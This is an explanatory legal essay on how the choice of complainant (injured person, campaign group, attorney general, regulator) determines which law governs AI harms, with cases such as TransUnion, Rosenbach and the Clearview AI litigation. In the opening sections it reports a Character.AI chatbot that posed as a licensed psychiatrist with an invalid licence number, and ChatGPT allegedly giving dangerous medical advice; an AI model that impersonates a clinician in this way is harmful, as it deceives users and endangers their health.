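# How the choice of complainant shapes which law governs AI harms

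## From an AI harm to a legal claim

Few legal systems have a single body of law for harm done by artificial intelligence. A person whom an AI system injures, misleads or wrongly turns down for a flat has to bring a claim under law mostly written for other purposes: privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, accidents and defective products, or the rules of one trade, such as medicine or lending. The same facts often fit several of these. In algorithmic pricing, for example, a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that this can be a privacy harm because of the surveillance behind it, an economic harm because of the higher prices, and a bias harm when those prices track race or religion.

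Legal classification means treating a set of facts as one kind of wrong rather than another. It matters because each body of law has its own rules about who may use it, what they must prove and what they can get. The classification depends a good deal on the complainant, meaning whoever starts the legal process. This may be an injured person, a group, a company, a campaign body, a state attorney general (the chief law officer of a US state) or a regulator.

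Two 2026 lawsuits over medical advice from chatbots suggest how the choice of complainant affects the legal claim. In May the state of Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, investigators had found a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The state relied on its medical licensing law and asked for an order to stop. In July Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT advised him to stay "recliner-bound" through repeated dizzy spells, and that he then suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries of the lungs. Winters also accuses the company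 of practising medicine without a licence, but he adds a negligence claim and seeks damages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The complainant cannot explain every difference between the cases, because the first chatbot posed as a doctor and the second only advised like one. Still, Pennsylvania could sue without finding anyone who had fallen ill, while Winters could hardly have claimed damages for negligence without an injury.

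### Naming, blaming, claiming

Before a harm can become a legal claim, someone has to notice it. The usual account of this early stage, *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981), divides it into three steps. In naming, people tell themselves that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they hold someone else at fault and think that something might be done about it. In claiming, they ask whoever they blame for a remedy, and if the response is refusal or delay, the claim becomes a dispute. Their example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that ten years of the work would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a disease for which anyone could claim compensation only when the workers stopped taking this for granted. Most potential disputes end at these early steps, and Felstiner and colleagues suspected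 that naming mattered more than anything that came after it.

AI makes it harder for people to name a harm. A rejected applicant may not know that software ranked the applications, and a user who gets poor answers cannot see the better answers that other people get. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025), in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, found that no US state required insurers to tell customers when AI had helped to set a price or review a claim. But about half the states had adopted a model bulletin that requires insurers to tell the regulator, so the regulator can name a harm that the customer cannot. People dealing with government are not much better off. According to Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a 2024 federal memorandum directed agencies to give people notice of AI and a way to opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped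 both but kept the agencies' inventories of their AI systems. They also found a framework in North Carolina that directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but disclaims any enforceable right to the notice.

Blaming is also difficult because several firms may have contributed to one answer: the developer of the model, the business that put it on its website, and perhaps a supplier in between. A user who followed bad advice may also blame himself, which in Felstiner and colleagues' account makes a complaint less likely. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harm, found that in many cases the only public response was a company statement, with no redress.

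*The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a later review of 572 articles by Hammerslev, found that people go back and forth between the three steps as lawyers, friends and institutions respond. Felstiner and colleagues had already noticed that one person's successful claim could send many others back to naming. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages from the police over a strip search, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories.

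### From grievance to ruling

The remaining steps are legal, and a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. Passman* (1979) is a convenient guide to them. Congressman Otto Passman fired Shirley Davis because he had decided that her job must go to a man. The appeal court accepted that she had a constitutional right against discrimination but dismissed her case because it found that nothing entitled her to enforce it. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and separated four questions. Jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case. Standing is the complainant's stake in it, usually an injury. Cause of action, in the Court's sense, concerns whether the complainant belongs to the class of people who may bring the claim, and relief concerns what the court can give them. The Court has since become very reluctant to create missing causes of action itself, but lawyers still need to answer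 all four questions.

Lawyers also use "cause of action" in an older sense, for the facts that make up the wrong. Together, the two senses make a cause of action a set of facts that legally entitles a given complainant to a remedy. For rights under a statute, the legislature decides who that complainant is. For example, Congress passed an act in 1970 chiefly to protect investors, but the Court recalled in *Davis* that only the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, could go to court to enforce the duties in question. A statute that lets individuals sue over a breach creates a private right of action. Action by a regulator, prosecutor or attorney general on the public's behalf is called public enforcement.

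The next step is the forum, the court, tribunal or agency that decides the complaint. Once a complainant has set one in motion, Felstiner and colleagues wrote, it determines "the rules of relevance, cast of actors, costs, delays, norms, and remedies". The available remedies shape what people ask for well before a case is decided. Some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product. But courts award money for accidental injuries, so these victims end up claiming money, and lawyers encourage this because their fee comes out of the award. Complainants against chatbot companies are trying to resist this pressure. In a suit over drug advice from ChatGPT, a family wants damages and also an order that OpenAI pause its healthcare products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

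### Who complains, and for what

Injured people and their families mostly want compensation, and often an admission or a change in the product. Groups may sue together in a class action, though Felstiner and colleagues observed that many class actions are only individual disputes combined for efficiency. Companies complain when an AI system costs them money or breaks into something of theirs.

Campaign groups want a rule or a precedent but often have no injury of their own to sue over, so they tend to recruit someone who does or ask officials to act. In June 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained to officials about chatbots that posed as therapists. The coalition sent the same complaint to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all fifty states and the District of Columbia, and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer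 regulator.

An attorney general has the widest choice of law. In February 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, set out how the state's existing civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust statutes apply to AI (Buchalter, *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI*, 2026). A regulator usually has only its own statute and expertise. Felstiner and colleagues describe agencies as looking for disputes that advance their policy or justify their budget, and discouraging those that call for skills they lack. One company can therefore face claims under different laws. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under licensing law, while Kentucky accused it of exposing minors to harm in breach of state consumer law (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026).

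### Five bodies of law

Privacy and data protection law protects people's control over information about themselves. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data, and a stronger one for health data. Anyone can complain to a national data protection authority that a company has used their data in breach of these rules, but to win compensation in court they must also prove that the breach caused them damage. The United States has no general federal equivalent. Brennen and colleagues count more than twenty states with privacy statutes that let people see, correct and delete their data, but officials handle nearly all enforcement. The well-known exception is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which lets individuals sue over face and fingerprint data taken without consent.

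Consumer protection law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Proving deception means showing that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to their decision. Under the federal statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no greater benefit offsets. Only the FTC enforces that statute. State consumer protection laws cover similar ground and are enforced chiefly by attorneys general, though many states also let consumers sue. California, Oregon, New Jersey and Massachusetts have all made clear that biased AI decisions can violate their laws. The weakness of these state laws, Brennen and colleagues note, is that they mostly apply after the harm and do not require anyone to test a system first.

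Discrimination law forbids worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, in settings such as work, housing and credit. A complainant can prove intent or, under several US statutes, disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Disparate impact is useful in cases about software because often nobody intended to discriminate. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to abandon it as far as they can, but the order leaves Supreme Court precedent on housing in place, so private complainants can still use the argument even though federal officials now avoid it.

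Tort law compensates people for injuries that others wrongfully cause. In negligence, the complainant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. In strict product liability, the complainant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must show that the product was defective in its design or because it lacked a warning. Lawyers commonly plead both. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a Californian complaint, lists negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. US courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product. A new EU directive counts software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

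Sectoral law governs a single trade, and a complainant has to prove a breach of that trade's rules, often without having to show that anyone was harmed. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes a provision under which a court can stop unlicensed medical practice without proof that anyone "is individually injured". Some legislatures have now written AI into such rules. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

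Many newer AI statutes belong to a different tradition, risk regulation, which requires companies to assess and reduce dangers in advance. Kaminski warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that such laws typically do not compensate injured people. A complainant who wants compensation must usually bring a claim under another law.

### One chatbot, several complaints

In a hypothetical case, a property company in California gives its tenants a chatbot for repairs and everyday questions. A tenant whose first language is Vietnamese writes that she has a fever and back pain, and the chatbot replies that she has strained a muscle and should rest for a week. In fact she has a kidney infection, which spreads to her blood and puts her in hospital. The company keeps the conversation and shares it with the chatbot's developer. It later emerges that the chatbot gives shorter and less accurate answers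 to people who write imperfect English.

| Complainant | Law they would reach for | What they would have to prove | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant | Tort and product liability | Carelessness or a defect, and that earlier treatment would have spared her the worst | Damages |
| A fair housing group | Housing discrimination law | Worse service for non-native speakers, with language standing in for national origin | A change to the chatbot, perhaps damages |
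| The attorney general | State consumer protection law | The company misled tenants about what the chatbot could do | Penalties, an order to stop |
| The medical board | Licensing law | The chatbot practised medicine or posed as a clinician | An order to stop |
| A data protection authority, had the tenant lived in Lisbon | GDPR | The company kept health data without a valid ground | A fine, deletion of the data |
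| The property company | Its contract with the developer | The chatbot fell short of what the developer promised | Its money back |

The privacy breach is of little use to the tenant's lawyer, except that the stored conversation is the best evidence of what the chatbot told her. A regulator who ordered its deletion too early would ruin her case. The fair housing group, unlike a single tenant, can send the same symptoms in fluent and in broken English and compare the answers. It would then have to persuade a court that medical chat is part of a housing service. California's Unruh Act, a civil rights statute for businesses, covers discrimination based on primary language, but in a case like this it requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in a chatbot. If the chatbot never claimed to be a clinician, the medical board would have to argue that "you have strained a muscle" is a diagnosis.

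The facts also limit which laws can apply. If the tenant had asked a general-purpose chatbot on her phone, housing law would not apply, whoever complained. A single complainant can also bring claims under several laws. The family in the overdose case pleaded negligence and defective design, along with claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and a state provision against AI that appears to give licensed medical advice.

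The choice of complainant can change which body of law governs a dispute. The tenant's case, for example, moves from tort to licensing law when the medical board brings it, in the same state and against the same company. Two better-known choices, forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage, can change the result but leave the dispute within the same body of law. Forum shopping is a complainant's choice among courts that could all hear the same claim. Winters, the Florida man, filed in San Francisco, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, but in a Florida court he would still have been an injured man suing for damages. Regulatory arbitrage is a company's choice of regulator. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European base takes the lead on cross-border cases, and many American technology companies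 have put that base in Ireland.

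## Who is allowed to sue

A complainant who has found a suitable law still needs a court that will hear the claim. In the United States, federal and state courts have different rules on who can sue. Someone who could recover $1,000 in an Illinois state court for a breach of a privacy statute may find that a federal court in the same city won't hear the claim.

### Standing in federal court

The US Constitution limits federal judges to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a person who sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that affects them in particular. The defendant must have caused the injury, and the court must be able to remedy it.

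In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Court applied this test to an automated error. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit-reporting companies, sold a service that checked people's first and last names against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, the dealer's credit check wrongly flagged him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute that lets consumers claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful breach without proving loss. *Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021), a critique of the decision, reports that the jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeal court cut the total from more than $60 million to $40 million.

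In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that most of the class lacked standing to sue in federal court. TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 members to businesses, which the majority treated as a concrete harm, much like defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false alert on file because of the same breach, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone during the period in question. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* explains that wrong information in an internal file was not enough for standing. The class also argued that a business would very likely request the remaining reports eventually. The majority replied that a risk of future harm might justify an injunction but could not justify damages, according to the Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*.

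Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, relied on the separation of powers. Congress can create a cause of action, but only people concretely harmed by a violation can sue on it in federal court. Otherwise, he reasoned, private litigants would decide when and how to enforce federal law, which is the executive branch's role. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, answered that courts had long let people sue over violations of their own private rights without proving damage.

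The decision did not change TransUnion's duties under the statute, but afterwards only regulators could enforce them in federal court for the 6,332 people whose files had not been shared. Many AI outputs are like those files, because a company holds a score or label that it may never pass on. If a tenant-screening system wrongly rates a woman as a bad risk, she may have to wait until a landlord sees the rating before she can claim damages in federal court.

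### A bare breach in Illinois

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, and Illinois courts take almost the opposite approach to biometric data. The leading case is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019). In 2014, staff at an amusement park had Alexander Rosenbach, a 14-year-old on a school trip, scan his thumb for a season pass. BIPA requires a company to explain in writing why it is collecting a print and how long it will keep it, and to get signed consent. Neither Alexander nor his mother received that explanation or signed a consent. His mother sued on his behalf and alleged no other harm.

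BIPA gives a right of action to anyone "aggrieved" by a breach. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if these are higher. Six Flags argued that a technical breach did not make anyone aggrieved. All seven judges disagreed, because under Illinois law a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal right, and BIPA gives people a right to control their biometric data.

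The judges supported this reading by comparing two other Illinois statutes. A private claim under the state's consumer fraud act requires actual damage, while a claim under its AIDS confidentiality act does not, and BIPA is worded like the second. So an Illinois resident whose face is added to a database without consent, but who loses nothing as a result, has a claim under privacy law but not under consumer law. This gives Illinois lawyers a good reason to classify an AI harm as a breach of privacy whenever the facts allow. BIPA had already produced far more litigation than any other American biometrics statute when Jones Day (2019), a firm that defends companies, predicted that the ruling would bring still more.

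The gap between the two systems led to an odd argument in the Seventh Circuit's *Thornley v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Clearview AI had copied billions of photographs from social media and sold a search engine for faces, largely to police forces. In March 2020 Melissa Thornley sued the company in an Illinois state court under three provisions of BIPA. Clearview moved the case to federal court, and she dropped it. In May she filed a narrower case that relied only on the provision forbidding companies to profit from biometric data and covered only people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation of the law itself. Clearview moved that case too. To return to state court, Thornley had to argue that she lacked standing in federal court, while Clearview argued that she had it.

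The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, sided with Thornley and sent her case back to state court. The judges recognised that she had drafted her complaint "to steer clear of federal court", and said that plaintiffs may generally do this. They suggested allegations that could have given her standing, such as that Clearview had deprived her of the chance to profit from her own data, or that its sales had spread an invasion of her privacy to more people. Without such an allegation, the provision was only a general rule against a market in such data. The court compared it to the regulations that let people possess parts of certain protected birds but not sell them.

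Thornley's lawyers therefore chose their court by choosing how to describe the harm. They presented the photographs and sales as a breach of a rule about trade, though they could have presented them as an invasion of her privacy. To do this, she gave up her claim that Clearview had collected her data without consent, which an earlier decision of the same court suggests would have kept her in federal court. BIPA governed her case in either court, so the example supports a claim about forum and remedy more than one about which body of law applies.

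### Statutes that leave individuals out

Even a complainant with standing cannot sue under a statute that gives them no right to do so. Legislatures often leave enforcement of new AI rules to the attorney general. New York did this in its 2025–26 budget, which sets requirements for AI companions (chatbots designed for continuing relationships) and for prices that an algorithm sets using personal data.

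Private lawyers then look for an older law that lets individuals sue over a breach of the new rule. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* explains that a New York consumer might argue that a breach of the pricing rule is also a deceptive practice under the state's general consumer statute. Plaintiffs have had mixed success with this argument. Even when it works, they cannot claim the penalties reserved for the attorney general, and they may struggle to show what they lost. In a Californian case over misleading discounts at Kohl's department stores, the judge ended the claim because none of the proposed ways of measuring the customers' loss worked.

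Plaintiffs prefer old statutes that offer a fixed sum without proof of loss. ZwillGen's *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026) lists wiretapping and biometric laws among those that plaintiffs now use against AI companies. In one case it describes, a caller sued ConverseNow, which takes telephone orders for restaurants with a voice system, for allegedly using customers' calls to improve that system. The caller claimed eavesdropping under a 1967 California statute that offers $5,000 per violation, and the court let the claim proceed. The caller had a strong financial reason to call this wiretapping, although using customers' data for training without paying them looks like a problem of data protection, or perhaps of property.

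A campaign group that cannot find an injured person to join its suit may still be able to bring one, because California's highest court counts staff time diverted to fighting the practice as the group's own loss. Officials can sue without showing an injury, as Pennsylvania did over the supposed psychiatrist.

### Class actions and the trouble with small claims

In a class action, one person or a few people sue for everyone in the same position. Small claims need this because it makes no sense to spend more on a case than it can bring in. Wilf-Townsend explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2025, *Washington University Law Review*) that AI makes the problem worse, because proving that an algorithm was at fault may require experts, elaborate tests and a long fight over access to the system. In one of Wilf-Townsend's examples, a sound claim for $100,000 is worth bringing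 if the case costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. Members of a class can share the cost of the experts.

A US class action can proceed only if a court certifies the class. For damages, questions common to all the members must usually outweigh the individual ones. AI can help or hinder certification. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion, largely because many different managers had made the decisions. Wilf-Townsend argues that the women would have had an easier task if one algorithm had made them. Tenants are using this kind of argument against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many landlords at once. But a company can also use AI to treat each customer differently. If a chatbot tells every investor something different, a court may have to examine the conversations one by one to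 decide who was deceived.

This gives lawyers another reason to prefer laws under which everyone suffers the same wrong, whatever the system's output. One of Wilf-Townsend's examples is a job applicant who sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a video interview that an AI tool had assessed, allegedly for honesty among other things. He could have complained of an unfair or biased score, but then each applicant's result would have mattered. Instead he claimed that the interview was an illegal lie detector test under Massachusetts law, so that everyone who took it would have the same claim, including those who got the job.

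Wilf-Townsend also discusses wrongs that only a group can prove. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot steers 5,000 customers towards products that earn the firm more, and an honest chatbot would have steered only 4,000 there. The firm has wronged 1,000 people, but nobody can tell which ones. Each customer has a one in five chance of being among them, well short of the more-likely-than-not standard in civil cases. Wilf-Townsend suggests calculating the total loss of 1,000 customers and dividing it among all 5,000. This would pay 4,000 people for losses they did not suffer and compensate the real victims for only a fifth of their losses. He accepts this drawback because the alternatives are to pay nobody or to make the firm pay five times the total loss. Courts have been reluctant to adopt similar schemes for people exposed to toxic substances, and he thinks legislatures may have to create the rule.

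Writers disagree about how much class actions can achieve for the authors and artists suing AI developers for copyright infringement over training data. Chang, in a note on generative AI, argues that under current Supreme Court doctrine courts cannot certify the great majority of proposed classes that seek actual damages. Lou (2026), in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes*, is more hopeful. He starts from *Bartz*, in which the AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. He argues that such a settlement puts a price on the works and so helps to show that a market for licences exists. Harm to a potential market counts against a company that pleads fair use, the main defence in these cases. If Lou is right, a group of complainants can change the law for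 later ones without getting a judgment.

Class members' interests can also conflict when their rights come from different states. *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Seventh Circuit rejected a nationwide Clearview settlement because nobody had separately represented the claimants who would receive the least. The settlement gave ten shares to each Illinois claimant, five to each claimant in three other states and one to everyone else.

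### Arbitration clauses

Many consumers never reach class certification because the company's terms of use require them to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. Some states used to strike down terms that banned class actions. The Supreme Court stopped them in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), holding that federal arbitration law displaces such state rules.

An arbitration clause generally binds only the people who agreed to it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law could sue an employer, and even seek damages for one particular worker, although that worker had signed an arbitration agreement. An attorney general can rely on the same reasoning. People who never agreed to the contract can usually sue too, with exceptions such as claimants who rely on its terms. The people in Clearview's database,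 for example, had never opened an account with the company, so it could not hold terms of use against them. A chatbot's paying subscriber may therefore find it harder to get into court than a bystander harmed by the same chatbot.

Plaintiffs' lawyers can make arbitration expensive for a company by filing thousands of individual claims at once, because the company has to pay an administrative fee for each. Companies have responded with rules that group the claims into batches. The law professor Alexi Pfeffer-Gillet calls these rules "convoluted" in the abstract in Public Citizen's *Pfeffer-Gillet article on batched arbitration*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit advises companies to keep their arbitration terms up to date for this reason.

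### The European routes

Articles 77 to 82 of the GDPR give individuals several legal routes at once. A person who objects to what an AI company does with their data can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the breach took place (Article 77). If the authority rejects the complaint, or does not report on its progress within three months, they can take the authority to court (Article 78). They can also sue the company directly, usually in their own country (Article 79). Article 81 lets a court pause its case when a court in another member state is already dealing with the same matter.

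Article 82 entitles people to compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In a case decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2023, the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess residents' political leanings, and it had linked one man to a party he disliked. The postal service had not shared the guess with anyone, but he was upset and claimed €1,000. The Court confirmed that he had to prove harm as well as a breach, but held that national courts may not require the harm to reach any particular level of seriousness. This rule falls somewhere between those in *Rosenbach* and *TransUnion*. The Austrian had a false label in an internal file, much like the 6,332 Americans without standing, but he could still try to prove that it had distressed him.

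People can ask a non-profit body to bring these cases for them under Article 80 of the GDPR. Member states may also let such bodies act without being asked, though not to claim compensation. The Representative Actions Directive, which countries have had to apply since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations, mostly consumer associations, sue over breaches of a long list of EU laws that includes the GDPR. An organisation seeking an order to stop a breach does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was negligent. It can also seek compensation for a group of consumers. Each country decides whether its own residents must opt in to the group or are included unless they opt out, but consumers who live abroad must always opt in.

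A German case from 2025 shows that an organisation can go to court without an injured client. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, unless they objected. The consumer association of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to prevent this. It argued that Meta needed users' consent under the GDPR. It also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, which restricts combining personal data from different services.

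The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models, which the GDPR accepts as a ground for using data without consent, and that Meta could not achieve this as well by less intrusive means. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, and users could object or make their accounts private. The judges also found that Meta was not unlawfully combining data, because it was not linking information about individual users across its services. German law allows no further appeal in such urgent proceedings.

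The Irish data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta, had decided not to stop the training. Without the consumer association's lawsuit, no German court would have considered whether the training was lawful before it began. But the Cologne judges agreed with the Irish authority, and the Hamburg authority then dropped its own plan for urgent measures. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from the Dutch foundation SOMI because the foundation had waited too long to call the matter urgent. Both courts ruled in urgent proceedings, so neither decision is a final ruling on the training's lawfulness.

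### Does a wide right to sue invite abuse?

Companies have good reasons to want strict standing rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), which campaigns for business interests, welcomed the *TransUnion* requirement because it stops Congress from authorising lawsuits over virtually anything. One example of what companies fear is the Illinois case brought by Latrina Cothron, a manager at the White Castle hamburger chain, who sued because employees had to scan a finger to see their pay slips. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate breach of BIPA, and the company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. A company facing such a sum will want to settle even if it has a good defence. Frankfurt Kurnit similarly argues that weak claims can produce large settlements when they are expensive enough to defend.

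Solove and Citron reply that regulators lack the staff and money to pursue every violation, so Congress uses damages as a bounty to recruit private plaintiffs. They add that in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Congress gave consumers the right to sue in exchange for severely limiting their state-law claims for defamation and invasion of privacy. A court that takes away the right to sue leaves consumers with very little recourse. Solove and Citron also doubt that a false terrorist label is harmless while it stays on file, because someone who knows about it may not apply for a loan or a job.

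Strict standing is also an unreliable protection for companies. The Washington Legal Foundation itself notes that the federal rule does not stop state courts from hearing claims that federal courts turn away, and that Justice Thomas thought *TransUnion* might prove a "pyrrhic victory" for defendants. Thornley had already sued in state court before *TransUnion* was decided. When state courts also turn a claim away, enforcement falls to officials. Judge David Hamilton, who agreed with the result in *Thornley*, warned that Congress would have to rely more on federal agencies, which do not face the standing requirement.

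The White Castle case was alarming because of the amount at stake, which a legislature can limit without taking away anyone's right to sue. The Illinois court had invited the legislature to reconsider the damages. In August 2024 the state amended BIPA so that repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one breach. Constangy's *Moving ahead*, written for employers, concludes that the threat of very large awards has receded. People in Alexander Rosenbach's position can still sue without proving any harm beyond the breach.

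## Face recognition under privacy, consumer and data protection law

Since 2020, campaign groups, class-action lawyers, the state of Vermont and regulators in six European countries have acted against Clearview AI, the company in Thornley's case, over the same database. Clearview's AI system turns each face in the photographs it has copied into a faceprint, a set of numbers describing the face's shape. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other photographs of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The results can reveal someone's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Hamilton (2026) points out in *In re Clearview AI*, a federal appeal ruling on the class actions. The database held about three billion photographs when the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and more than 60 billion by 2025, according to the National Law Review.

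Facebook's face tagging allows a similar comparison, with a company that could afford to pay. Illinois users, the state of Texas and the FTC each challenged the feature under a different law.

### The campaign groups' order

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020, together with its Illinois branch and four local groups. Some of these groups work with survivors of sexual assault and with sex workers, for whom a face search engine is particularly dangerous. An abusive former partner with access could use an old photograph to find someone who had moved away. Under BIPA, the groups had to show only that Clearview had broken the statute's consent rules. They asked the court to make Clearview delete the faceprints of Illinois residents and stop collecting new ones without consent, according to the ACLU's *In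 Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law* and its case page.

The May 2022 settlement took the form of a consent order, which a judge signs so that the court can punish a breach. Clearview agreed to permanently stop giving private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database, apart from some narrow exceptions in BIPA. It also may not serve anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Illinois residents can ask the company to block their faces from search results, but they must upload a photograph to do so. Clearview did not have to delete the faceprints it already held.

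Even if Clearview had lost at trial, the judge probably could not have imposed the nationwide ban, because BIPA protects people in Illinois, but Clearview could agree to it in a settlement. The ban restricted the company less than it might seem, since Clearview had already told a federal court in May 2020 that it was closing its private accounts. The order made that promise permanent. It did not stop Clearview from serving government customers outside Illinois, and Hamilton notes that the company has served only government agencies and their contractors since the settlement, if not earlier. The limits specific to Illinois expire in 2027.

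### A class paid in equity

The ACLU's settlement paid nothing to the people in the database. Eleven class actions, which a federal judicial panel had sent to Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago, sought money for them. Their claims depended on where they lived. Illinois residents could sue under BIPA, while Californians, New Yorkers and Virginians relied mainly on laws against using someone's identity for profit. Everyone else could claim only unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense.

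The Illinois claims alone were worth far more than Clearview. If the database held one in ten of the state's 12.8 million residents, BIPA's lower rate of $1,000 each would come to about $1.28 billion. The company's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, and the retired judge who mediated the case reported that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The class's lawyers therefore settled for the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, about $51.75 million at the January 2024 estimate. The class would be paid if the company went public, merged or was sold. Otherwise, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval.

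Clearview accepted no new limits on its business in the settlement. All eight people who had represented the class refused to sign, and the lead lawyers found four others. The lead lawyers suggested that the refusals came from disagreements over strategy, because attorneys for the original eight had variously proposed seeking only a court order against Clearview, litigating until it went bankrupt, or suing its customers.

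The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected before Judge Coleman that the settlement would let Clearview go on collecting and selling people's faces while its victims waited for a payment that might never come. They also thought the lawyers' share, up to 39.1% or roughly $20 million, was too high. By the time of the appeal the group had grown to 24 states, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reported their argument that Clearview should at least let everyone in the class opt out of the database. Two class members who appealed argued that the payment would grow with the invasion of privacy that the lawsuit was meant to stop.

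Judge Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. She reasoned that only the Illinois residents had a strong claim to an order against Clearview, and that the order the ACLU had obtained already covered much of what they could have won. She added that a settlement is a compromise, so it does not have to give the class a complete victory.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled Judge Coleman's approval in July 2026 only because of the lack of separate representation. Hamilton's opinion found nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or with the lack of an injunction. Courts usually award money for unjust enrichment, and the objectors could not name one biometric class action in which a court had granted an injunction for it. State unjust enrichment laws also differ so much that a single national injunction would be nearly impossible to write. The case went back to Coleman, who must examine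 Clearview's revenue herself if the parties propose a similar deal.

The attorneys general thus had a good policy argument, but people outside Illinois had no law under which they could win the relief the attorneys general wanted for them. The judges said so, and left the decision on Clearview's business to legislatures.

### Vermont's consumer protection suit

Vermont has no equivalent of BIPA, so its attorney general, Thomas Donovan, relied mainly on consumer protection law when he sued Clearview in March 2020. He wanted the company to delete Vermonters' photographs, give up its profits, compensate consumers and pay $10,000 for each image it had collected (Kelley Drye, *Facial Recognition Tech Enforced by Vermont AG Under State Privacy*, 2020).

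In *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc*, Clearview objected that the people in its photographs were not its consumers because they had never bought anything from it. Judge Helen Toor of the Vermont Superior Court rejected this argument in September 2020, because the statute's definition of a consumer as a buyer applies only to lawsuits by individuals, not to those by the state. An ordinary Vermonter whose face was in the database therefore could not have sued under the law that the attorney general was using on their behalf.

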